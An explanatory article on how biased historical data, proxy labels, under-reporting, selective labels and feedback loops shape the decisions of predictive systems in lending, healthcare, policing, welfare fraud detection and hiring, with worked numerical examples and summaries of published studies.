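# How biased historical data and feedback loops shape the behaviour of AI decision systems

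## How a decision system's outputs become its future inputs

Banks, police forces, hospitals and employers use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, where patrols go, which patients receive extra care and who reaches a job interview. A decision system consists of such a model and the rule, and often the people, that turn its predictions into decisions. The model learns from records of earlier cases, so it can pick up inequality and error from them. The system's decisions also affect which new records are created and what they contain, and a later version of the model learns from those records. A feedback loop is a path from a system's decisions back to the data or the people it later works with. Some loops increase the bias they start with, while others leave it unchanged or even remove it.

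### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan. The lender wants to know how able she is to repay, which nobody can observe directly. It does have features, which are recorded facts about her such as her credit score. It also has training data, which pairs the features of each earlier borrower with a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict (here, whether the borrower repaid). A model fitted to this data uses her features to estimate her probability of repayment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest way to turn that estimate into a decision, which is to apply a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and her estimate is 0.93, the lender approves the loan.

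Over the next three years she repays or defaults, and that outcome becomes her label. Her features and label can then be added to the data for retraining, which means fitting a new version of the model to data gathered while the previous version was in use. If her estimate had been 0.85, the lender would have refused her and never learned whether she would have repaid.

Real lending data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the cases that received a particular decision. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US platform that approves and prices loans with no human intervention. The audit data included the platform's risk variables for 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refused ones, but repayment histories only for a separate set of 79,251 loans that the platform had funded.

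Engineers call a system closed-loop when its output returns as an input, and open-loop when it does not. A rainfall model that meteorologists refit every month is open-loop because the forecast has no effect on the rain, so retraining alone does not close a loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction for decision systems: a system that added every case to its dataset, whatever the decision, would be open-loop with a memory. The lender's system is closed-loop because approval determines whether a case gets a label.

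### Three kinds of bias

"Biased data" can mean several things, and feedback acts on each differently. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts the sources of harm by the step at which each arises. Three of its categories matter most for feedback.

Historical bias is inequality in the world that appears even in accurate data. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the facts. Better data cannot settle whether it should, because that is a question of values. In lending, if past exclusion has left one group with fewer savings, even accurate records will show that group as less able to repay.

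Measurement bias arises when a recorded quantity reflects what it is meant to measure more accurately for some groups than for others. Most features and labels are proxies, which stand in for something unobservable. Arrests, for example, stand in for crime, but they are a biased measure of it if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct.

Representation bias is a shortage of data about some part of the population. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on several kinds of pictures from under-represented countries.

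Suresh and Guttag show why the distinction matters in practice with an invented example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates too low. He also collects more records of women, but this doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records repeat the assessors' judgement.

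### Five routes from decision back to data

Pagan and colleagues classified feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision alters. Their scheme covers every case in the 27 papers on feedback loops they checked it against, though they note that finer divisions are possible.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college | Representation |
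| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded features | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The outcome | A high-risk prediction brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier | Measurement |
| ML model | The training set | A hiring model learns about the skills of the people the firm hired and of nobody else | Representation |

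The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. If a college publishes its admission rule and a student responds by learning more mathematics, the student has changed, which is an individual loop. If the student instead pays for coaching that raises only the test score, the loop is a feature loop, because only the record has changed, and the college is left with a worse proxy than before. Pagan and colleagues call both reactions adversarial, meaning strategic rather than malicious. They concede that researchers often model a change in the person when they mean a change in the record.

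All five loops can run at once in lending. The outcome loop needs a lender whose predictions affect its prices. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited is such a lender, because it aims for a higher return on loans where it expects to lose more of the principal. Their audit did not address whether its higher rates caused extra defaults.

The feedback loop through the training set also affects the test data. Developers usually assign each new record at random to either the training or the test data, as Pagan and colleagues point out in an appendix. A lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid therefore lacks those people in its test data too, so its accuracy figures can look fine even when the model is wrong about them.

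### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance and a balancing loop damps it. The older names, positive and negative feedback, are confusing because some authors use "negative" to mean harmful. Whether a reinforcing loop grows without limit or a balancing loop settles down depends on how strong the loop is.

A small calculation makes the point. Suppose the default rate that a lender records for some group overstates the group's true risk by *b* percentage points in every round, for reasons outside the loop. Suppose also that each point of overprediction pushes up the group's interest rates, and so adds *g* points to the default rate the lender records next. The number *g* is the feedback strength: how much the recorded outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit. If the lender refits its model to the latest records each round, the overprediction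 *e* follows the rule

*e* (next round) = *b* + *g* × *e* (this round).

If *b* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, the error starts at 2 points, rises to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and levels off at *b*/(1 − *g*) = 4 points, twice its initial size. If *g* = 0.9 instead, it levels off at 20 points. The error keeps climbing only if *g* is at least 1, and even then it must stop somewhere, since a default rate cannot exceed 100%.

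The rule above is linear and reinforcing, yet it settles for any *g* between 0 and 1, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the case when they write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. They are right that some kind of ceiling can stop a runaway loop from growing, and that balancing loops can be unstable too. Suppose the lender gives easier repayment terms to borrowers it rates as risky, so that overprediction lowers recorded defaults and *g* is negative. When *g* is −0.5, the error settles at about 1.3 points, less than with no loop. When *g* is −1.5, the correction overshoots and the error goes 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25, with wider swings each round.

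A stable model can still be unfair. In the first case, the lender's model eventually reaches a stable point, where retraining no longer changes it, but it is still 4 points wrong.

### Five loops on a simulated platform

To see how each loop affects bias, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend, such as a video. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. The platform cannot observe interest, so it uses a proxy, the share of relevant recommendations the user has clicked on before. A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to past clicks, turns that share into a predicted chance of a click. The platform recommends the item when the prediction exceeds 0.5, and retrains the model after each round. The users fall into two groups, but the model has no data on who belongs to which. Average interest is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3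 in group 2 in every run except the one for the feature loop.

In the sampling run, users who get no recommendation leave. A newcomer replaces each one, and the simulation picks the newcomer's group in proportion to the current mix of users, on the assumption that people attract others like themselves. Group 2 starts as a slight majority, with 504 users, so the loop has no initial under-representation of the group to amplify. After 10,000 steps, the group has 89 users, and it stays near that level.

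The feature loop had the opposite effect. Both groups had the same average interest this time, 0.5, but the platform's records understated group 2's interest by 0.2. As the proxy took in new, accurate observations of behaviour, the understatement shrank, and it had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. The proxy would have stayed wrong if the new clicks had been as skewed as the old records.

In the training-set loop run, the platform began with a useless model and trained it only on data from users to whom it recommended the video. The error for group 1 soon fell to nearly zero, but the model stayed poor for group 2 much longer. It improved for group 2 only because random noise occasionally lifted one of those users over the threshold. This noise had the same effect as exploration, the practice of deliberately deciding some cases against the model's current estimate to learn their outcomes.

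Bias grew in the two remaining runs. When recommendations shaped users' interests, those interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened, which increased historical bias. This result depends on the assumption that people lose interest in whatever the platform does not show them. In the outcome run, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. The first model was unbiased, but after roughly 10,000 steps of retraining it overstated group 1's interest by about 0.2 and understated group 2's by about as much. By then it predicted clicks well, so a test against click data would not have revealed the bias.

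These runs show what each loop can do under rules the researchers chose. The figure of 89 comes from one replacement rule and one pair of averages, and a different rule for newcomers could change it. Evidence from systems that keep retraining is still scarce. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) adopted the five-loop scheme and looked for studies that had tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds, either in simulation or on live users. They screened 347 papers and found 24. All but two dealt with recommender systems, and only one study covered lending, healthcare and policing. Their search terms favoured recommenders, so the imbalance may be somewhat exaggerated.

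### What "emergent" means

The term "emergent bias" goes back to 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three origins of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, and technical bias comes from the design and its constraints. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the people or circumstances around a finished system no longer match what its designers assumed. In 2018, Roel Dobbe and co-authors described emergent bias in dynamical terms, as a feedback phenomenon in which the system's own decisions help change the circumstances around it. Pagan and colleagues took their use of dynamical systems theory from that work.

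Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that comes from a system and its surroundings interacting over time and is written into neither alone. The collapse of group 2 is an example. At the start, the recommender's code contained a threshold and no mention of groups. The users were split almost evenly between two groups, one less interested in the video than the other. The fall to 89 users required the threshold, the difference in interest and the users' habit of leaving to interact over thousands of rounds.

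Although the researchers wrote every rule in the simulation, feedback makes its behaviour hard to work out on paper. Pagan and colleagues explain that when one component only feeds the next, a model of the whole system follows directly from models of its parts. When the output returns as an input, deriving a model this way is generally practical only for special classes of system, such as linear ones like the lending rule above. For other systems, researchers have to run simulations.

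## How past decisions and measurements bias the training data

The lending calculation above assumed that the records overstated one group's risk by *b* points. Such errors arise when records measure a proxy, copy earlier decision-makers' judgements or miss some events. Accurate records can also carry historical bias.

Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, illustrates how accurate records can reflect unequal treatment. Suppose a technology company trains a model to predict which applicants will do well there. If the company is hostile to women, fewer of its female employees will get credit for their work or be promoted, and the personnel files will record this accurately. The model then learns that women are unlikely to succeed. That forecast may even be right for that company, so the company would have to change how it treats people, because more careful record-keeping would not help.

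An accurate count can also be a misleading measure. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using days worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability. If a woman took maternity leave, the count is correct, but it makes her employment look less stable than it is.

### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy commercial models to help choose the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

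The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

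The model looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict, but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy for health, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

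Both results hold because the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, along with mistrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how much care these patients need.

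To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above that threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a benchmark, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a working model would have to predict.

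A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
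| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group but was a less accurate guide to total cost. That loss of accuracy matters much more if the programme exists to save money than if it exists to help the sickest.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

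Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but their choices barely changed the share of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. The researchers say the doctors made a small correction, but the reported P-value of 0.83 provides no evidence that they did.

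### Copying earlier judgements

Sometimes the label is a person's opinion or decision, as with the assessors' ratings that caused the engineer's attempt to fail in Suresh and Guttag's example. The most frequently cited case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based his account on interviews with five people familiar with the project.

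Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool scored candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the particular terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

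The Amazon case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin's sources did not say what outcome the models learned to predict, so the bias could have come from past hiring decisions, the shortage of women among the applicants, or both. The same sources said the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

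Many employers now screen applicants with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing instead of one firm's files. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour in a stage called post-training. These models could pick up the prejudices of recruiters in general. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this by adapting a method economists use to study human employers. They created pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

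The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. In an earlier field experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

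Gao and colleagues think post-training first overcorrected the human pattern and later moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained. Their results do show that a model's bias can differ from the bias in the human decisions behind its data.

A single audit also does not settle the direction of a model's bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly from older generations, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé came in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt told them to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one.

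The two audits asked for different outputs and varied different things. Gao and colleagues changed only names. Keita and colleagues also changed pronouns and descriptive wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". They found that where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, these explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording explained the rest. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cautions that language models are also very sensitive to how an audit presents the options and whether it allows them to decline to choose.

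### Crimes that never enter the record

Policing data are incomplete in a way that loan or hospital data usually are not, because many crimes are never recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that the victim may not report a crime, or the police may not record the report. In Kensington, the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

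Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year, but the police record 60 in district A and 30 in district B. A model fitted to these records predicts 60 and 30 for the next year, and if nothing changes, its measured error is zero. Yet it rates A as twice as dangerous as B when they are equally dangerous, and a police force that divides 30 patrols in proportion to the predictions will send 20 to A and 10 to B. Retraining the model preserves the error if the police keep recording the same share of crimes in each district. If patrols add the crimes they discover to the data, the division of patrols can become more and more uneven.

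Patrols are split wrongly because the two districts' recording rates differ. If the police recorded 40% of crimes in both districts, the totals would be too low but the patrols would be split correctly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, used one reporting probability for every neighbourhood, so it leaves out such differences. It lists this among its limitations.

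Reporting rates can also change over time. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime in Bolivia, counting actual and reported crimes separately and making reporting depend partly on trust in institutions. In such a model, a reform that increases residents' trust can raise police figures while crime stays the same.

In response to the charge of biased data, PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of crime-prediction software, said that it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, which depend heavily on where officers go. The developers of HunchLab, another crime-prediction product, said that their data came from victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether reported incidents alone are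 a safe basis for prediction.

Researchers used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, that asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates in the city's 19 districts ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match each district's population and victimisation rate, then used its reporting rate to simulate which crimes would be reported. They fitted one model to all the simulated crimes and another to only the reported ones. Both models were of the type PredPol used, in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of crime nearby. Every day, each model picked as hot spots the 50 cells with the most predicted crime, each cell covering one square kilometre.

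The model trained on complete data chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes shifted them towards districts where people report more. Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate in the city (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), received on average only 20.4% of its true number of hot spots. Kennedy, where residents reported 28% of crimes, received 126.1%. A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes in each cell, produced similar disparities.

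The neglected districts included Usaquén, one of the wealthiest in Bogotá. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low reporting rate of 17%. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link between a district's wealth and the model's errors, and they warn that other cities may differ. Their simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, so the disparities arise without feedback.

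An obvious correction is to divide each prediction by the local reporting rate. This works perfectly in the two-district example, where 60/0.6 and 30/0.3 both equal 100. In the Bogotá simulation, it brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often chose the wrong cells, because chance affects how many crimes are reported in each cell. If three crimes occur in a cell and victims report each with probability 0.3, there is a 34% chance that the police hear of none, and the corrected estimate is still zero. A neighbouring cell with three crimes and two reports would get an estimate of 6.7. Accurate correction would need a separate reporting rate for every cell. Another problem is that the survey recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crimes happened.

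Training data can be missing features as well as labels. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) found that under-reported features typically widened disparities in real data, and that standard methods for missing data typically failed to fix this. Those methods fill in blanks, but an unrecorded event often looks the same in the data as one that never happened.

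### Why deleting the group variable fails

The health-cost model was biased even though it excluded race. It learned to predict spending, which was lower for Black patients than for other patients with the same illnesses. Removing protected attributes, the characteristics such as race and sex that discrimination law covers, is a common proposal for reducing bias, but it did not help here because the fault was in the label.

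Other features can also reveal the group. Suppose each of the two districts has ten blocks, with ten crimes per block, but the police record six crimes per block in A and three in B. An analyst deletes the district's name but keeps a feature for whether a block has high rents, which is true of nine blocks in A and one in B. The model now predicts (9 × 6 + 1 × 3)/10 = 5.7 crimes for a high-rent block and 3.3 for a low-rent one. It still predicts about 1.7 times as many crimes for a typical block in A as for one in B, down from twice as many with the district's name, even though the true numbers are equal. This false difference would disappear if no remaining feature were connected to the district, but few real datasets are like that.

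Language models can infer an applicant's ethnicity and gender from a résumé even when it has no name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The language models they tested identified both attributes with scores above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, the models tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, even though the qualifications were the same. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them.

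The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so real résumés probably reveal less. Languages were the strongest clue to ethnicity. Tan and colleagues removed the markers one type at a time, leaving languages until last. One model's ethnicity score barely changed until they removed languages, when it fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Because no other markers remained by then, the test does not show that removing languages alone would hide a candidate's ethnicity.

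Wrong labels do the most damage when a model can tell the groups apart. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered seven datasets common in fairness research. They removed records of the disadvantaged group, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the other features predicted group membership. They then tested models trained on the altered data against data without these changes. Removing records caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume, but false labels could be far more harmful when other features revealed the group.

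Deleting an attribute such as race or district can also make bias harder to correct. An analyst can't divide crime counts by the right reporting rate without knowing which district each crime came from, and Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap in care only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

Keeping the attribute and imposing a fairness rule is not a reliable fix either. Many of these rules require a model to be equally accurate for each group, and the crime model above meets that requirement because its recorded error is zero in both districts. In a lending example with a mismeasured label, Baumann found that every rule that relied on the label failed. Requiring equal approval rates, which does not use the label, removed the disparities in one version of the example, but only because the error there was a constant shift.

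## Learning only from the cases the system selects

A lender can be wrong about a whole group of people even if every entry in its files is accurate, because the files contain repayment histories only for the people it approved. This problem, known as selective labels, is also common outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

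### Why wrong refusals last

When a lender approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the training data and the next version of the model rates similar applicants lower. If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the data contains no record of the mistake, so the next version is likely to repeat it.

Small groups are the most likely to be shut out by chance. Suppose the members of two groups both repay 85% of the time, and a lender approves a group only if its recorded repayment rate is at least 80%. The lender has records of 20 past loans to the smaller group and 200 to the larger one. The smaller group falls below 80% if 15 or fewer of its 20 borrowers repaid, which happens about 17% of the time. The larger group falls below 80% if 159 or fewer of its 200 borrowers repaid, which happens about 2% of the time. The lender then refuses the group for good, since a group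 that gets no loans cannot improve its record. The lender applies the same rule to both groups, without prejudice, but is roughly eight times as likely to shut out the smaller one.

A lender ought to refuse a group whose members repay only 75% of the time, but with 20 loans on file, the group has about a 41% chance of reaching the 80% bar by luck. Approval leads to more loans, and once the lender has 200 records, the chance that the recorded rate is still 80% or higher is only about 6%. New loans therefore tend to correct overestimates, while groups that are refused produce no new records, so the errors that survive are mostly underestimates. The small groups shut out in the first case have an average recorded rate of about 72%, against a true rate of 85%.

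Real lenders rarely keep a separate tally for each group. A model that pools all borrowers protects a small group if its members look like everyone else on paper, but the same bad luck can still exclude people with any rare combination of features. The 17% also assumes a single check, and the risk of exclusion is higher if the lender rechecks after every loan.

### Testing a model against judges

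Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model is better than the people it would replace. American bail decisions are the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant would return to court or commit another crime. Researchers can check that prediction only for defendants who are released. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, the judge may also set an amount that the defendant must pay to be released, so which outcomes are missing can depend on who can pay as well as on the judge's view of the risk.

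In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors compared a model with judges in New York City. In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both results depend on releasing some people whom the judges detained. Nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to estimate it from similar defendants who went free. That estimate is too optimistic if judges detained people because of something they noticed in court that isn't in the files.

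*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called *contraction* that avoids most of this guesswork. It needs judges who differ in leniency and receive their cases at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest. That leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. If 9 of these 70 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70, the model chose better at that release rate. The comparison is fair because random assignment should make the two caseloads equally risky on average.

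Contraction can't test a release rate above 90%, and the model can never release someone whom the most lenient judge jailed. The method also becomes unreliable if that judge handled few cases.

Later work has extended this idea and identified its limits. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to establish when the data are enough to determine a model's error rate, since one judge might release a person whom another would detain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values when decision-makers know more than the records contain. To get a single figure, it has to assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone had some chance of being selected.

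### When selection means suspicion

A city searching for fraud learns the truth only about the people it investigates. If it wrongly suspects someone, the investigation produces a record that can correct the error, but undetected fraud leaves no such record. Innocent people therefore have to go through an investigation before the error can be corrected.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of having broken the rules, on purpose or by mistake. It selected the highest-ranked recipients for investigation, on average 1,000 a year. Some investigations involved only a document check, while others included home visits. The investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained one version of the model and its training data.

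The training data described people the city had already investigated. Some had been chosen at random, but others had been chosen because of anonymous tips, by the model itself in earlier rounds, or in "theme investigations" of a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The inflated rate did little harm by itself, because the city ranked people and selected those with the highest scores, and raising every score equally leaves a ranking unchanged.

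Uneven selection across groups is more serious. Rotterdam's dataset contained 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880. Age was nonetheless the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. Mixing selection methods could also create false patterns. Suppose tips uncover a violation 60% of the time and theme investigations 30%. If 80% of the women in the data came from tips and 80% of the men from theme investigations, the recorded violation rate would be 54% for women and 36% for men, even if the true rates in the population were equal.

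Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that included the model's own selections, creating a feedback loop. It is unknown whether this loop made the bias worse. Lighthouse Reports analysed only one version in detail, and the city did not release the labels, so the journalists could not compare the model's errors across groups.

The city's random samples could have helped, because they showed the true rate of violations among all recipients, and a large enough sample would have shown the rate for each group. But Rotterdam combined them with the cases from tips and theme investigations in the same training data.

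Amsterdam had the problem of inflated rates that Rotterdam's ranking had avoided. It also trained its model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's manual process flagged only about 7% of recipients. The model flagged anyone who scored above a fixed threshold of 0.56. In a pilot from June to August 2023 it flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports attributes partly to the mismatch between those rates. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, whereas before the city adjusted it, it had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess flags but would not have explained this reversal. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

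Before the pilot, Amsterdam tested the original model on old applications and asked experts to reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lending, like most fields, does not allow such a harmless check.

### Paying to learn

The simplest form of exploration is to approve at random a few of the applicants the model would refuse. The small group described earlier repays 85% of the time, but its record is only 15 repayments out of 20. If its next 20 loans go as expected, 17 borrowers will repay, and the record will rise to 32 out of 40, exactly the required 80%. A lender that approves 5% of the group's applicants would need about 400 applications to make those 20 loans. Random approval is therefore slow, but it costs little if the refused applicants repay at close to the required rate. If they repay 75% of the time, 20 loans will bring about five defaults, one more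 than the lender's requirement allows, and if they repay half the time, about ten.

Bandit algorithms choose more deliberately. The name comes from a gambler deciding which slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play, when trying a new machine costs money but may reveal a better one. One common type scores each option by the highest value reasonably consistent with the data. The small group repaid 15 of 20 loans, a rate of 75%, but with so few loans the usual 95% margin of error is about 19 points. The group's score is 94%, so the lender starts approving it again. The margin shrinks as records accumulate. If the group's true rate is 75%, its score falls below the lender's 80% bar after about 290 loans, by which time the lender has had roughly 14 more defaults than that bar allows.

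*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this type of algorithm on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company's recruiters turned down about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and 90% of interviews ended without a hire. The researchers trained two models on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the firm would hire an applicant it interviewed. Each model then selected as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had, and was retrained after every 100 applicants. The standard model picked the people with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for applicants with unusual features, and this bonus shrank as the model gathered data on similar people.

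| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters did, but they had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool. The model that explored produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. That gap had closed by the end of the period, though the estimates were noisy.

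Selective labels also affect the hiring figures for the models. Many of the people the models chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances of being hired from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if the recruiters did not act on information missing from the data. The assumption is reasonable here, since recruiters saw little beyond the standardised online application and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants who got past a strict recruiter were no more likely to get the job than those who got past a lenient one. If recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better.

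The study is weaker evidence that exploration corrects mistaken beliefs. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months, so the change in who got interviews came from the bonus. The test was retrospective, which partly explains the apparent lack of learning. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five.

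To study learning directly, the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon began to select many more of them. The standard model eventually did too, but much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants to begin with. The permanent exclusion in the lending example is therefore an extreme case, because a model that still selects a few members of a group can eventually correct itself.

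Exploration also leaves fewer interview places for some applicants. Asian applicants made up 57% of the recruiters' interviewees but 43% of the exploring model's, partly because they were so common in the data that the model gave them little bonus for being Asian. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63% and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' figure. The blinded model was slightly worse at finding people the firm would hire. A quota that made the standard model's choices match the makeup of the applicant pool did much worse, lowering the estimated hiring rate to about 10%. The researchers think this is because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, while strong minority candidates do not arrive at a steady rate.

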